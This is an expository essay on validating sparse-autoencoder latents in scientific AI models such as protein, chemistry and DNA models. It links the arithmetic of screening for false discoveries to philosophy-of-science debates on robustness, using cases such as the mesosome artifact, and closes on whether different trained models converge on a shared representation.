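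The share of latents without a label depends heavily on which labels are available. *RumiFold* (2026), which describes a language model trained to fold proteins, compared latents with more than 9,000 Swiss-Prot concepts. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) tested latents from Geneformer, the single-cell model, against five databases and counted a latent as labelled if it had a statistically significant match in any of them.

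| Model | What counts as a label | Share of latents labelled |
|---|---|---|
| ESM-2, small version | F1 above 0.5 with a Swiss-Prot annotation | under 20% |
| RumiFold | Match to a Swiss-Prot concept | 13.7% |
| Geneformer | Significant match in any of five databases | 52.4% |
| ESMC | Description written by AI agents | 100% |

In RumiFold's random baseline, an untrained dictionary had labels for 1.1% of its latents, about a twelfth of the trained dictionary's share, so most of the matches depend on learned directions. Part of the training used Gene Ontology terms, which raised the number of active-site concepts with a dedicated latent from 13 to 19 out of 69. These terms give a protein's function but not the position of its active site, so the model must have learned more than the terms themselves, even though training on human labels might be expected to improve its agreement with other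 human labels.

AI agents sorted all 16,384 of ESMC's latents into 14 categories, including 3,096 structural motifs, 2,984 ligand-binding sites and 269 sequence motifs. This complete coverage is less impressive than it looks, because a language model asked to describe a latent will nearly always produce a description. The model has to draw on biology that people have already written about, so it might well describe a new motif as the nearest familiar one.

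*Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* reports a harder test. Its baseline was BLASTp, a standard program that finds similar proteins whose labels researchers can copy. BLASTp identified the right enzyme subclass for 80.5% of test proteins, compared with 85.6% for a simple classifier using the latents. For 123 of the 974 proteins, BLASTp found nothing similar. A version of the classifier that used only which latents were active ranked the right subclass in its top five for 62% of those proteins. The researchers also removed whole subclasses from the training data and tested whether the latents could be used to predict which of seven broad classes the missing enzymes belonged to. These predictions were right in 47.7% of cases, against 26.6% for a method based on three-letter fragments of sequence.

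So the latents carry information about enzymes beyond close resemblance to labelled examples, although biologists already knew the answer for every enzyme in the test. The same paper lists 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins that may be enzymes. The researchers found these groups by searching for enzyme-related words in the names of known protein domains, not by using latents. Experiments have not yet tested the candidates.

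### Labels copied from similar proteins

Curators often study the evidence for one protein and then copy its annotation to relatives with similar sequences, without experiments on those relatives. Swiss-Prot marks these annotations "by similarity". Curators don't use ESM-2 for this, but they and the model both rely on sequences, so some of the agreement between a latent and the database may come from sequence similarity alone.

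Suppose that, of the 60 zinc-binding sites in latent 4,117's test set, experiments established 12 and curators inferred the other 48 by similarity. The latent hits 45 sites, which could be 9 of the 12 and 36 of the 48, or 2 of the 12 and 43 of the 48. The second result would be likely if most of the inferred sites belonged to one large family that the latent detects. The F1 is 0.82 either way, but in the second case the latent misses 10 of the 12 sites established by experiment. Scoring those sites separately would distinguish the two cases, but the test set would be much smaller.

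### Chemistry and materials

Chemistry offers more reliable labels, because many of them follow directly from a molecule's structure. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) studied SMI-TED, a model that reads molecules written as strings. Their SAE turned the model's 768 numbers per molecule into 6,144 latents. One latent detected nitrate groups with an F1 of 1.000, while the best neuron's F1 was 0.056. This is encouraging because only about one in a thousand of the training molecules contains a nitrate group, and the SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues tested on planted features mostly missed the rare ones. But a chemist can already find every nitrate group with a simple pattern search, so the latent is not a new finding.

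A more surprising latent fired on just three compounds, all of which act on the three main opioid receptors. Two are close structural relatives, but the third is no more similar to them than a random molecule might be. The largest structure the three share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so it can't explain the latent by itself. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the latent reflects a mixture of structure and drug action. But among thousands of latents, a few may fire on small groups of molecules that happen to have something in common. A latent for opioid activity should also fire on many other known opioids. A better test would be to predict, before looking at any activity data, which other molecules the latent groups with these three.

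This is very little evidence compared with the work on proteins. Cohen and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply SAEs to a chemistry language model. It covers one model, and they say it needs stronger baselines. SMI-TED belongs to a family of models for materials research, but it reads individual molecules, so its latents are not evidence about crystals or alloys. They also don't show what an SAE would find in an interatomic potential.

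### The prophage latent in Evo 2

Some rediscoveries come from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* describes latents for genes, for the folded shapes of the proteins they encode, and for prophages, which are stretches of viral DNA inserted into a bacterium's genome.

The prophage latent also fires on spacers in CRISPR arrays. In these arrays, a different spacer sits between each pair of copies of a short repeated sequence. Many spacers are fragments of phage DNA, which the bacterium keeps and uses to recognise the same virus again. ScienceBlog concludes that Evo 2 learned the connection between spacers and phages from sequence statistics alone.

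Biologists made that connection in 2005 by comparing spacers with phage genomes, so the latent is a rediscovery. It is more informative than the nitrate latent because it links two things that look quite different in a genome. A biologist who had seen it in 2004 would have had a good hypothesis to test. However, the people who picked out this example already knew the answer, which weakens it as evidence that latents can lead to discoveries. A fair trial would list all the unexpected connections that latents suggest and count how many are wrong.

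The latent might also fire because of phage-like sequence in the spacers or because of the regular layout of the array. One control is to keep the repeats and replace each spacer with random letters. If the latent still fires, the layout is enough. Another is to move real spacers into ordinary bacterial DNA, away from the repeats. Firing there would show that the latent responds to the spacer's own sequence. A response to the layout alone might still be interesting, since the model would be treating a place that usually stores phage DNA as if it were phage DNA, but it wouldn't help a biologist tell which spacers came from phages.

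In *LAMBDA*, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) tested the prophage label on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. The latent fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes but was noisy or fired in unrelated places in others. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance. The latent scored 0.636, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier trained on Evo 2's activations and about 0.79 for the best existing prophage-finding program. The label is broadly right, but testing only a genome where the latent fired cleanly would have made it look more reliable than it is.

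### What an unlabelled latent could be

Latents without labels can be among the most important to a model. In *PairSAE*, Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied Boltz-2, a model that predicts how proteins and small molecules fit together and how strongly they bind. Most of the latents that best predicted the model's estimates of binding strength fired on the small molecule. Migliorini and colleagues left these latents uninterpreted because databases have few annotations for small molecules in these complexes.

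Suppose latent 7,302, in the same invented SAE as the zinc detector, fires on a short pattern in thirty proteins and matches nothing in Swiss-Prot. It might correspond to new biology, known biology that the database lacks, a known property with unfamiliar boundaries, or nothing in nature.

A gap in the database is the easiest possibility to check. One of Simon and Zou's latents fires on a single residue in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the annotation in Swiss-Prot. The exception looked similar around the same residue, and InterPro, which combines several databases, lists a Nudix motif for it. The F1 score had counted a correct detection as an error, but biologists had already recorded the motif outside Swiss-Prot. Reviewers on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, asked whether a BLAST search would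 have supplied the missing label, or whether it was already in TrEMBL, UniProt's automatically annotated collection.

Another of Simon and Zou's latents suggests where certain bacterial enzymes with no recorded binding sites bind a sugar compound and magnesium. Simon and Zou inferred these positions from one annotated protein and say they need further validation. If the positions are right, they would be a new fact about those enzymes, though not a new kind of binding site.

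A known property is harder to recognise when a latent's boundaries differ from those of the existing label. Three of their latents matched the label for one family of beta barrels, barrel-shaped structures in bacterial membranes. One was specific to that family and had an F1 of 0.998. The other two also fired on different beta barrels and had lower F1 scores, 0.793 and 0.611. A latent that responded to even more kinds of barrel could fall below 0.5 and count as unlabelled, although structural biologists would recognise it at once. Another of their latents detects the hexapeptide beta helix, which biologists have known about since the 1990s but Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

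Absorption makes the boundaries even stranger, as with the latent for metal-binding sites outside zinc fingers. A researcher could therefore check whether a short combination of known properties, such as "A but not B", predicts when latent 7,302 fires. If one does, the latent isn't a new concept, but it could still be useful. For example, if it divided a known family of enzymes into two groups that later turned out to respond differently to a drug, that division would be a discovery.

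The possibility that a latent reflects nothing in nature deserves more weight when the latent has no label. In Simon and Zou's control with shuffled weights, no latent matched Swiss-Prot, so every latent was unlabelled. A latent may lack a label because it is a new discovery or because the model contains nothing to find. The tests described earlier for seeds, random baselines and distant species can help to separate these cases.

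New biology becomes more plausible as other explanations fail, but it also needs evidence of its own. Laboratory measurements can provide some without relying on labels. In deep mutational scanning, researchers make thousands of single changes to a protein and measure how well each version works. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* reports that mutations tended to do more damage when they silenced labelled latents at more positions along the protein. The same comparison would work for latent 7,302. If mutations that silenced it also tended to reduce function, and they were nowhere near a known site, the latent might mark a functional site that nobody has recorded. But it might only be tracking conservation, since mutations at positions that evolution has kept unchanged usually do more damage. Before concluding that the site is new, the researcher would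 have to show that the latent predicts damage better than a plain measure of conservation does.

### How many promising latents would be real

Even a good set of checks will produce many false discoveries if real ones are rare. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 unlabelled latents, and 1% of them, or 100, correspond to something true and new. A screen, such as requiring a latent to recur across seeds and hold up in distant species, passes 80% of the real ones and 5% of the others:

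real latents that pass = 0.80 × 100 = 80

false latents that pass = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

share of passes that are real = 80 / (80 + 495) ≈ 14%

So about six of every seven latents that pass are false, although the screen rejects 95% of false latents. The result depends far more on some of the assumptions than on others:

| Change to the example | Share of passes that are real |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
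| Screen passes every real latent | 17% |
| Screen passes only 1% of false latents | 45% |
| 10% of the latents are real | 64% |

Nobody knows what share of latents are real, and the 1% is only an illustration. But the calculation shows why a screen's success with labelled latents is a poor guide to its success with unlabelled ones. If 60% of the latents in a labelled group were real, 96% of those that passed the same screen would be real. A researcher who measured the screen's reliability on that group would expect one false result in every 25 passes among the unlabelled latents, but would get more than 21 if only 1% of those latents were real.

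In the search for prophages, Lindsey and colleagues reviewed by hand all 305 regions that at least two models had flagged as prophages but that the reference data didn't list. They judged 22 (7%) likely to be phage DNA and another 92 possible. The remaining 191 had only weak signs of phage or looked like something else. Few candidates were judged likely even though finding another prophage is easier than finding a new kind of biological object. The candidates came from classifiers, not individual latents, so these results give only a rough idea of what to expect from latents.

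The screen is useful even with a low success rate. If 14% of the latents that pass are real, a laboratory that tests twenty of them can expect about three discoveries, whereas twenty latents chosen at random would probably yield none. That makes the screen a good way to propose hypotheses, which is the use of opaque models that Duede defends, but 14% is too low to justify announcing all 575 as findings.

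A second screen could improve the odds considerably if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, 64 real latents and about 25 false ones would pass both screens, so 72% would be real. But the false prophages suggest that mistakes can have shared causes. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that most of the flagged regions were genuine mobile DNA that resembles prophages, and this resemblance could cause another model to make the same mistake. If the second screen passed all 495 false latents that passed the first, only 11% of the survivors would be real, slightly less than after the first screen alone.

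## Why agreement between independent methods counts as evidence

A second screen is worth running only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. Scientists relied on this idea long before anyone looked for features in neural networks. They call a result robust if different methods all produce it, and they call it triangulation when they deliberately test one claim with methods that have different weaknesses. Philosophers of science disagree about why agreement between methods counts as evidence and how strong that evidence is. One of their main test cases is the mesosome, a supposed bacterial cell structure that turned out to be an artifact.

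### The argument step by step

The case for trusting a robust result goes as follows:

1. Several methods give the same result.
2. Their errors are independent, so a failure in one method doesn't make a failure in another more likely.
3. If the result were false, every method would have to be wrong in the same way at once, which would be an unlikely coincidence.
4. The result is therefore probably true.

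*Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* (Schupbach, 2018) describes the philosopher William Wimsatt's 1981 argument that independent methods are unlikely to all mislead us. If each method misleads us with probability p and the failures are independent, n methods all mislead us with probability pⁿ. When p is 0.2, three methods all mislead us in 0.8% of cases.

That is the chance that every method fails, which differs from the chance that a result is false once the methods have agreed on it. The second chance also depends on how plausible the result was to begin with. Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use likelihood ratios, which can take this into account:

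odds after both methods agree = odds before × L₁ × L₂

L₁ is how often the first method gives this result when the claim is true, divided by how often it does so when the claim is false. L₂ is the same ratio for the second method.

The imagined screen for unlabelled latents passed 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones, so its likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.05 = 16. One latent in a hundred was real, so the starting odds are 1 to 99. Passing the screen raises the odds to 16 to 99, a 14% chance that the latent is real. Passing a second screen with the same rates and independent errors raises the odds to 256 to 99, a 72% chance.

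We can multiply the ratios like this only if passing one screen doesn't change the chance of passing the other, both among real latents and among false ones. Stegenga and Menon call this conditional probabilistic independence. The condition on false latents is usually harder to meet, because whatever lets a false latent pass one screen may also let it pass the next.

### Dense bodies and Avogadro's number

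Ian Hacking gave the best-known example in *Representing and Intervening* (1983). Electron microscopes show small dark dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. To check whether the microscope was creating the dots, biologists mounted slices of platelet on a tiny grid with a letter in each square. They photographed the slices with an electron microscope, then stained them with a fluorescent dye and photographed them again with a light microscope. The letters let them find the same part of the same cell in both photographs, and the dots had the same arrangement. Hacking argued that electron transmission and fluorescence are unrelated physical processes, so it would be a preposterous coincidence if both kept producing identical false patterns.

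Agreement is stronger evidence when the methods match on an exact arrangement, because that is less likely to happen by chance. Suppose a square has 100 places where a dot could be, and five of them contain dots. Two unrelated artifacts that each placed five dots at random would match exactly about once in 75 million tries. If both microscopes had merely shown "some dots", the agreement would have been weak evidence, since many faults produce dots. Likewise, two methods that pick out the same 45 residues in a set of proteins provide much stronger evidence than two methods that each find some latent related to binding.

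The two microscopes imaged the same slices, so comparing their images couldn't reveal damage from the cutting. But dense bodies show up in an electron microscope without any stain, which rules out staining, a common source of artifacts.

Another standard example is the physicist Jean Perrin's case for molecules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* (2012), Perrin had thirteen independent ways of determining Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance (18 grams, for water). *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (Stegenga 2009) mentions several ways to determine this number, including from radioactive decay, the radiation from hot objects, electrochemistry and Brownian motion (the jittering of small particles in a liquid). Perrin's values ran from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³, and the modern value is 6.02 × 10²³. The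 philosopher Wesley Salmon thought such agreement would be miraculous if matter did not consist of molecules and atoms.

Perrin's thirteen methods were not all equally independent. Four used Brownian motion and gave values between 6.5 and 6.9, all at least 8% too high. These experiments used similar suspensions of tiny resin grains, so they may well have shared an error. That would matter to someone who wanted the exact number, because the agreement would make the values look more accurate than they were. It matters much less to the claim that molecules exist, which would still hold if the number were off by 8%.

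### The mesosome

Electron microscopes work in a vacuum, so biologists have to prepare a wet cell before they can look inside it. In the 1950s they usually fixed bacteria with osmium tetroxide, which chemically preserves the cell's structures, then embedded them in resin and cut them into very thin slices. In some bacteria the slices showed a bag of folded membrane that seemed to grow inwards from the cell's edge.

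Nanninga (2023), in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'*, recalls how quickly biologists named the mesosome and proposed functions for it. Chapman and Hillier called the structures "peripheral bodies" in 1953. Fitz-James saw one in the middle of a bacterium in 1960 and named it the mesosome. A year later, Woutera van Iterson suggested that mesosomes were the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, which supply energy in animal and plant cells. Others noticed that mesosomes often touched the cell's DNA. Antoinette Ryter's slices led to a model in which a mesosome anchors the DNA to the membrane and splits in two so that the two copies of the DNA can move apart.

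The evidence for mesosomes looked varied. Stegenga and Menon report that Fitz-James used several fixation techniques and both electron and light microscopes, and claimed to have used a special stain to see mesosomes in living bacteria. They also report that biochemists purified mesosomes from several species and tested them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contradicts both points, stating that only electron microscopes could show mesosomes and that nobody managed to isolate them. Part of this conflict may be over wording, since biochemists could collect pieces of membrane and call them mesosomes without showing that the pieces had formed an organelle in the living cell.

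A newer technique, freeze-fracturing, avoided chemical fixation. Microscopists froze the cells, cracked them open in a vacuum and made a metal replica of the broken surface. At first even this seemed to support the mesosome. Nanninga (1968), in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching*, described the mesosome's envelope and how it differed from the cell's outer membrane. But over the next few years Nanninga concluded that mesosomes appeared in frozen cells only if osmium had reached the cells first:

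| Preparation | Mesosomes |
|---|---|
| Fixed with osmium, then sliced | Visible |
| Frozen without fixing, then fractured | Not visible |
| Fixed with osmium, then frozen and fractured | Visible |

The last row makes the comparison persuasive. If Nanninga had frozen only unfixed cells, a defender of the mesosome could have replied that freeze-fracturing can't show mesosomes. But it showed them in the fixed cells, so the defender would have to argue that mesosomes exist in living bacteria and disappear on freezing unless osmium has stabilised them. That was possible, but the inventors of the technique had found that frozen yeast cells could go on growing after they thawed, which was some evidence that freezing was gentle.

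When Nanninga presented these results at conferences, he met disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He ended a 1971 paper by advising only "some care" in drawing conclusions from fixed cells, and now says he had softened his opinion. His colleague Woldringh (2023), in *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, remembers emotional discussions in the laboratory that nobody could resolve.

Opinion gradually turned against mesosomes as more groups failed to find them in unfixed cells and studied what fixation did to membranes. In *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria* (1983), Dubochet, McDowall and colleagues then examined slices of frozen bacteria without fixing, staining or drying them. Cutting damaged the slices badly, but the damage always followed the direction of the knife, so they could recognise it. They confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts, which appeared in large numbers during osmium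 fixation. By the mid-1980s most microbiologists agreed.

Mesosomes were artifacts only when taken as evidence of an organelle. *Diaphorin*, a 2022 paper on a toxin from a bacterium that lives in a citrus pest, reports many mesosome-like membranes in bacteria exposed to the toxin and few in untreated bacteria.

Both groups went through the same preparation, so the *Diaphorin* paper treats the extra membranes as a sign that the toxin had altered the bacteria.

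### Whether robustness failed

Nicolas Rasmussen argued in 1993 that the mesosome counts against robustness as a test of what is real. As Culp (1994) summarises the argument in *Defending Robustness*, microscopists treated images from a variety of preparations as support for the mesosome for fifteen years, then concluded that the preparations had produced it. Rasmussen also denied that they had used robustness to choose between conflicting observations. He thought they were caught in the experimenter's regress, in which scientists judge a result by whether the method is sound and the method by whether it gives the right result.

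Rasmussen is right that agreement misled competent people for years. But many of the agreeing preparations used the same kind of chemical fixation, so the premise that their errors were independent was false. Stegenga and Menon call such cases pseudorobust. The argument is still valid, but the episode shows how hard its premise is to check, since few people at the time had reason to suspect that the osmium used in fixation was the common cause.

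Culp replies in *Defending Robustness* that a fuller reading of the research gives the opposite verdict. Culp argues that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, so microscopists were entitled to reject it. This fits the later years well, when results from freeze-fracturing, frozen slices and studies of fixation all counted against the mesosome. But the argument requires a way to compare the robustness of two conflicting bodies of data, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has produced such a measure. Counting the techniques on each side wouldn't be enough. Freeze-fracturing and frozen slices both involve freezing, so a defender of the mesosome could have accused the critics of relying on a shared step too.

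Answering that accusation requires knowing what freezing and osmium each do to a cell. Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, argues that microbiologists used this kind of knowledge in what he calls reliable process reasoning. They trusted a result when they had reason to trust the procedure behind it, and they gave up the mesosome when experiments showed that the fixatives damaged membranes. The philosopher Marcel Weber similarly holds that the microbiologists simply established that osmium causes mesosomes. Chemical fixation has since turned out to distort other membranes too. *Loose Morphology and High Dynamism of OSER Structures* mentions large bubbles of membrane that a fixative created in sea-urchin eggs.

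Hudson's account fits the decisive experiments best. Nanninga's comparison of fixed and unfixed frozen cells would have been strong evidence even if no other laboratory had repeated it with a different technique. Yet researchers usually discover that a procedure is unreliable by comparing it with another, which is the practice Culp defends. Agreement between methods and knowledge of how they work support each other, because we can't judge whether methods are independent without knowing how they work.

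### Six tests of one sample

A shared step can weaken the evidence for a claim whether the claim is true or false. Stegenga and Menon give the example of Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty, who argued in 1944 that genes consist of DNA. Dead bacteria of a dangerous strain could turn living harmless bacteria into dangerous ones, and the change was inherited. Avery's group purified the substance responsible and tested it in six ways. Its chemical composition, absorption of ultraviolet light, movement in an electric field and molecular weight all matched DNA. Enzymes that break down protein and RNA had no effect on it, but an enzyme that breaks down DNA inactivated it.

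Critics replied that the purified substance might contain up to 5% protein, too little for the chemical tests to detect, and that this protein might be causing the effect. All six tests used material from the same purification, so an impurity could have affected all of them. Avery's group was right, but the critics had correctly identified a weakness in the evidence.

Research on latents often relies on several tests that could all be wrong for the same reason. Suppose a researcher confirms latent 4,117, the hypothetical zinc detector, by its F1 score, by a written description that predicts when it fires, and by a probe trained to find zinc sites. If all three tests use proteins from a database in which most zinc-binding proteins come from one group of bacteria, a latent that detects that group rather than zinc could pass all three. A fourth test on the same proteins would do little to remove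 this doubt, but repeating just one of the tests on proteins from distantly related species could.

Even methods that share no step can mislead us when we combine their results. In an example from Stegenga and Menon, a detective has a list of murder suspects, half of them from La Jolla. The murderer left a blond hair and some type A blood. Among the La Jolla suspects, 60% are blond and 60% have type A blood, compared with 40% for each trait among the others. Either clue alone raises the probability that the murderer comes from La Jolla from 50% to 60%. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together lower the probability to 33%.

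Testing hair and testing blood are unrelated procedures, so the problem lies in how the traits occur together among the suspects. Stegenga and Menon admit that the example is contrived, and they don't suggest that such reversals are common. A milder version could arise with latents. A latent that fires on every leucine, an amino acid, will probably recur when someone retrains the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with a new seed, and it will fire in distant species too. The two tests have little in common as procedures, but this uninteresting latent passes both because leucine is so widespread.

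### Ruling out one rival at a time

Schupbach argues that statistical independence is the wrong way to understand what scientists gain from using different methods. His main example is Brownian motion. In 1827 the botanist Robert Brown saw particles from the pollen of one plant jittering in water. He first suspected that the unusual size and shape of that plant's pollen caused the motion, but pollen from other plants moved too. The motion could still have come from something alive in the pollen, but when Brown tried powdered minerals, including a fragment of the Sphinx, they also moved.

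These experiments used different particles but were otherwise nearly identical, so they shared most of their possible faults, such as currents in the water or vibration of the table. Evidence that one was unreliable would have been a good reason to doubt the others, so by Wimsatt's standard they were far from independent. Together they still made a strong case, which Schupbach explains by what each experiment could rule out. A new method is useful if the favoured explanation predicts that it will give the same result again, while a rival that has survived so far predicts that it won't.

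The effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose that after the first observation we give a 30% probability to moving molecules in the water, 50% to a vital force in living matter, and 20% to all other explanations. Both the molecules and the vital force predict that another plant's pollen will move. Only the molecules predict that powdered rock will. Suppose the other explanations predict movement half the time in each case. If the particles do move, the probability of the molecular explanation becomes:

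with another pollen: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.50 + 0.10) ≈ 33%

with powdered rock: 0.30 / (0.30 + 0 + 0.10) = 75%

The two experiments use the same microscope and the same water, but the one with rock is much better evidence for the molecular explanation because it eliminates the leading rival. The molecular explanation gains the most support here when that rival was plausible and fitted the earlier results well. Schupbach proves that this holds generally for rival explanations that can't both be true.

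His account also gives practical advice, unlike a general demand for "diverse methods". A researcher can list the remaining explanations for a latent and choose a test for each. Retraining the SAE with a different seed tests whether the latent depends on the seed, but doesn't address ancestry. Testing distant species does, and looking for the same latent in a model with shuffled weights can reveal that it merely detects amino acids. A bias in the database could affect any protein model trained on it, so finding the latent in a second such model is a weaker check than it may seem.

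With this approach, researchers can rule out only the rival explanations they have thought of. In the example, the 20% for other explanations never disappears, and in real cases nobody knows how large it should be. Few microscopists in 1960 would have listed "osmium makes membranes fold inwards" as a rival explanation of the mesosome. Using a method that differs in many respects at once can help, because it may happen to remove a cause that nobody suspected. But if the result then disappears, researchers won't know which of the differences was responsible until they vary them one at a time, as Nanninga did.

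### When methods disagree

Stegenga points out that in practice independent methods often disagree, and that the robustness argument doesn't help when they do. His example is the dispute over how influenza spreads. Clinicians thought it needed close contact, because outbreaks rarely spread over long distances and staff seldom caught it from patients unless they gave close care. Other researchers thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and an outbreak on a grounded aeroplane where the pattern of infected passengers fitted airborne spread. Health authorities had to decide which masks hospital staff needed, and British guidance appealed to the "balance of evidence" without explaining how to weigh a model against an outbreak.

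Stegenga goes too far in concluding that robustness is worse than useless in such cases, on the grounds that having several kinds of evidence creates the problem. Hey (2015), in *Robust and Discordant Evidence*, uses examples from clinical research to argue that robustness still has a role as an aim of inquiry. The mesosome case supports this reply. The conflict between fixed and unfixed cells prevented a quick verdict, but it led microscopists to investigate fixation, which settled the question. Disagreement is also less common in some fields than Stegenga suggests. Culp has argued that techniques for reading DNA use different chemistry and assumptions, and they often give the same sequence.

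When the error rates are known, the same multiplication as before also works for conflicting results. Suppose a researcher runs six independent tests on an unlabelled latent, each of which passes 80% of real latents and 5% of false ones. A pass multiplies the odds that the latent is real by 16, and a failure multiplies them by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21. Two passes and four failures multiply them by 16² × 0.21⁴, or about 0.5, so the odds are about half what they were before testing. But a paper that mentioned only the two passes could truthfully report that two independent methods had confirmed the latent, and a reader would multiply the odds by 256.

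Scientists seldom know the error rates of real tests, so Stegenga is right that they often lack a principled way to combine the results. He also raises the problem of how to count methods. Researchers often calibrate a new technique by adjusting it until it reproduces the results of an old one, so later agreement between the two is partly a result of the calibration. Similarly, if someone chose the settings of a new feature-finding method because they recovered the most Swiss-Prot annotations, its agreement with an SAE on those annotations would only weakly confirm either. Agreement on unlabelled latents would be more informative, because nobody had adjusted the method to produce it.

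### How much a shared error costs

The 72% figure for two screens depends on their errors being independent. The first screen left 80 real candidates and 495 false ones, and the second kept 64 of the real ones.

Now suppose that half of the false candidates pass again for the same reason as before, perhaps because they are amino acid detectors that are stable under almost any test. The other half pass at the usual rate of 5%:

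false candidates that pass = 247.5 + 0.05 × 247.5 ≈ 260

share of survivors that are real = 64 / (64 + 260) ≈ 20%

The second screen has raised the share of real latents only from 14% to 20%. Its likelihood ratio has fallen from 16 to about 1.5, although its error rates on a fresh set of latents would look the same as before. Much less overlap than this is enough to do serious damage:

| False candidates that pass again for the same reason | False candidates left | Share of survivors that are real |
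|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 72% |
| 10% | 72 | 47% |
| 25% | 142 | 31% |
| 50% | 260 | 20% |

When screens share a weakness, adding more of them weakens the evidence that the surviving latents are real. In the case where half of the false candidates share an error, a third such screen would leave 51 real latents and about 248 false ones, reducing the real share to 17%. This happens because the false latents with the shared property pass every time, while each screen removes a fifth of the real ones.

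Suppose instead that the third screen doesn't share the weakness. It compares each latent with latents from a shuffled model, and it passes 80% of the real candidates and only 5% of the false ones, including the amino acid detectors. It would keep 51 real latents and 13 false ones, so 80% of the survivors would be real. This illustrates Schupbach's point that the value of the third screen depends on whether it can rule out the explanation that the first two did not.

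Researchers may not know in advance whether their screens share an error, but a small experiment can give a clue. A laboratory could test twenty latents that had passed the first two screens. It could expect about fourteen to be real if the errors were independent, and about four if half of the false candidates had passed for a shared reason.

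## Whether agreement between trained models is independent evidence

An obvious way to check a feature found in one trained model is to look for it in another. If two groups train separate models and both represent the same property, how strongly their agreement supports the property's existence outside the models depends on whether both could have gone wrong in the same way. Some researchers make the broader claim that good models in general are converging on one representation of the world.

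### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different tasks. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real objects. On this view, images and text are both shadows of one world, so a good model of either should come to represent that world. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) lists three reasons Huh's group gave for expecting this: models that perform more tasks need to capture more about reality, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and networks tend to favour simple solutions.

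Huh's group compared image models with language models on 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. They compared which items are close together in each model, because the models' lists of activations have different lengths and arbitrary axes and so can't be compared number by number. For each picture, they found the ten nearest pictures in the image model and the ten captions nearest to its own caption in the language model. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the score is 0.3. The average score over all pictures tended to be higher for better language models.

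### Fifty-nine models of matter

Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, looked for the same effect in 59 models. These included models that take molecules as strings, models that take the positions of atoms, protein models and general language models. The researchers concluded that such models learn "a common underlying representation of physical reality".

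Their main score also starts from neighbours. For each molecule, material or protein, it takes the 25 nearest others in each model and keeps those on both lists. It also accounts for whether the models agree on how similar these neighbours are, and is scaled so that identical representations score 1. If all 25 neighbours were equally similar in each model, and ten were on both lists, the score would be 10/25, or 0.4.

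Models that take the same type of input agreed most, but models that take different types also agreed. On small molecules, string models agreed with some interatomic potentials more closely than Huh's image models had with language models. Agreement between protein sequence models and protein structure models was nearly twice as strong as in the best cross-type pairs for small molecules. An earlier abstract of *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, which covered 49 models, described the agreement across input types for molecules and materials more cautiously, as "modest".

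General language models, which nobody had trained to predict how atoms behave, agreed with the potentials about as well as the specialised string models did. That is surprising if the agreement reflects physics, but less so if much of it comes from something easy to read off a string, such as the number of atoms of each element in a molecule. Measuring how well a plain list of element counts agrees with each model would show how much agreement is possible without learning.

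The evidence for convergence comes from 1,000 structures in OMat24, a large collection of DFT calculations on materials. Potentials with smaller energy errors on these structures agreed more closely with the best model, UMA Medium. But UMA Medium had trained on OMat24. Another model that had trained on it would tend to predict these energies well and to resemble UMA, whether or not it had learned more about nature. Edamadaka and colleagues also found the trend among models of different sizes with the same design and training data, where differences in training data can't explain it. Yet the larger models may simply have learned the same dataset more thoroughly. Measuring the errors against laboratory experiments would help to show whether models that agree more closely have learned more about nature or only more about the dataset.

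### Shared data and shared failures

The same study gives good reason to doubt that the models are independent. On familiar materials, the models grouped first by training dataset. For example, an eSEN model trained on OMat24 was closer to a model of another design trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on a different dataset, MPtrj.

The number of models is misleading because many of them learned from the same data. Of the 33 interatomic potentials in the study, 29 were trained on at least one of three datasets, OMat24, MPtrj and sAlex. All three datasets rely on versions of the PBE approximation, so the potentials trained on them also share its errors. All eleven protein models were trained on the UniRef50 sequence collection, the Protein Data Bank of known structures, or both.

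The models behaved differently on OMol25, a collection of molecules that are larger and often less stable than anything most of the potentials were trained on. Edamadaka and colleagues took each molecule's nearest neighbour in one model and checked how it ranked in another. If it usually ranks near the top, the first model contains most of the second's information about which molecules are alike. On OMol25, most pairs of models contained most of each other's information in this sense, even though their energy predictions were poor. The researchers concluded that nearly all the models had collapsed onto the same representation, which lacked information needed to predict the energies.

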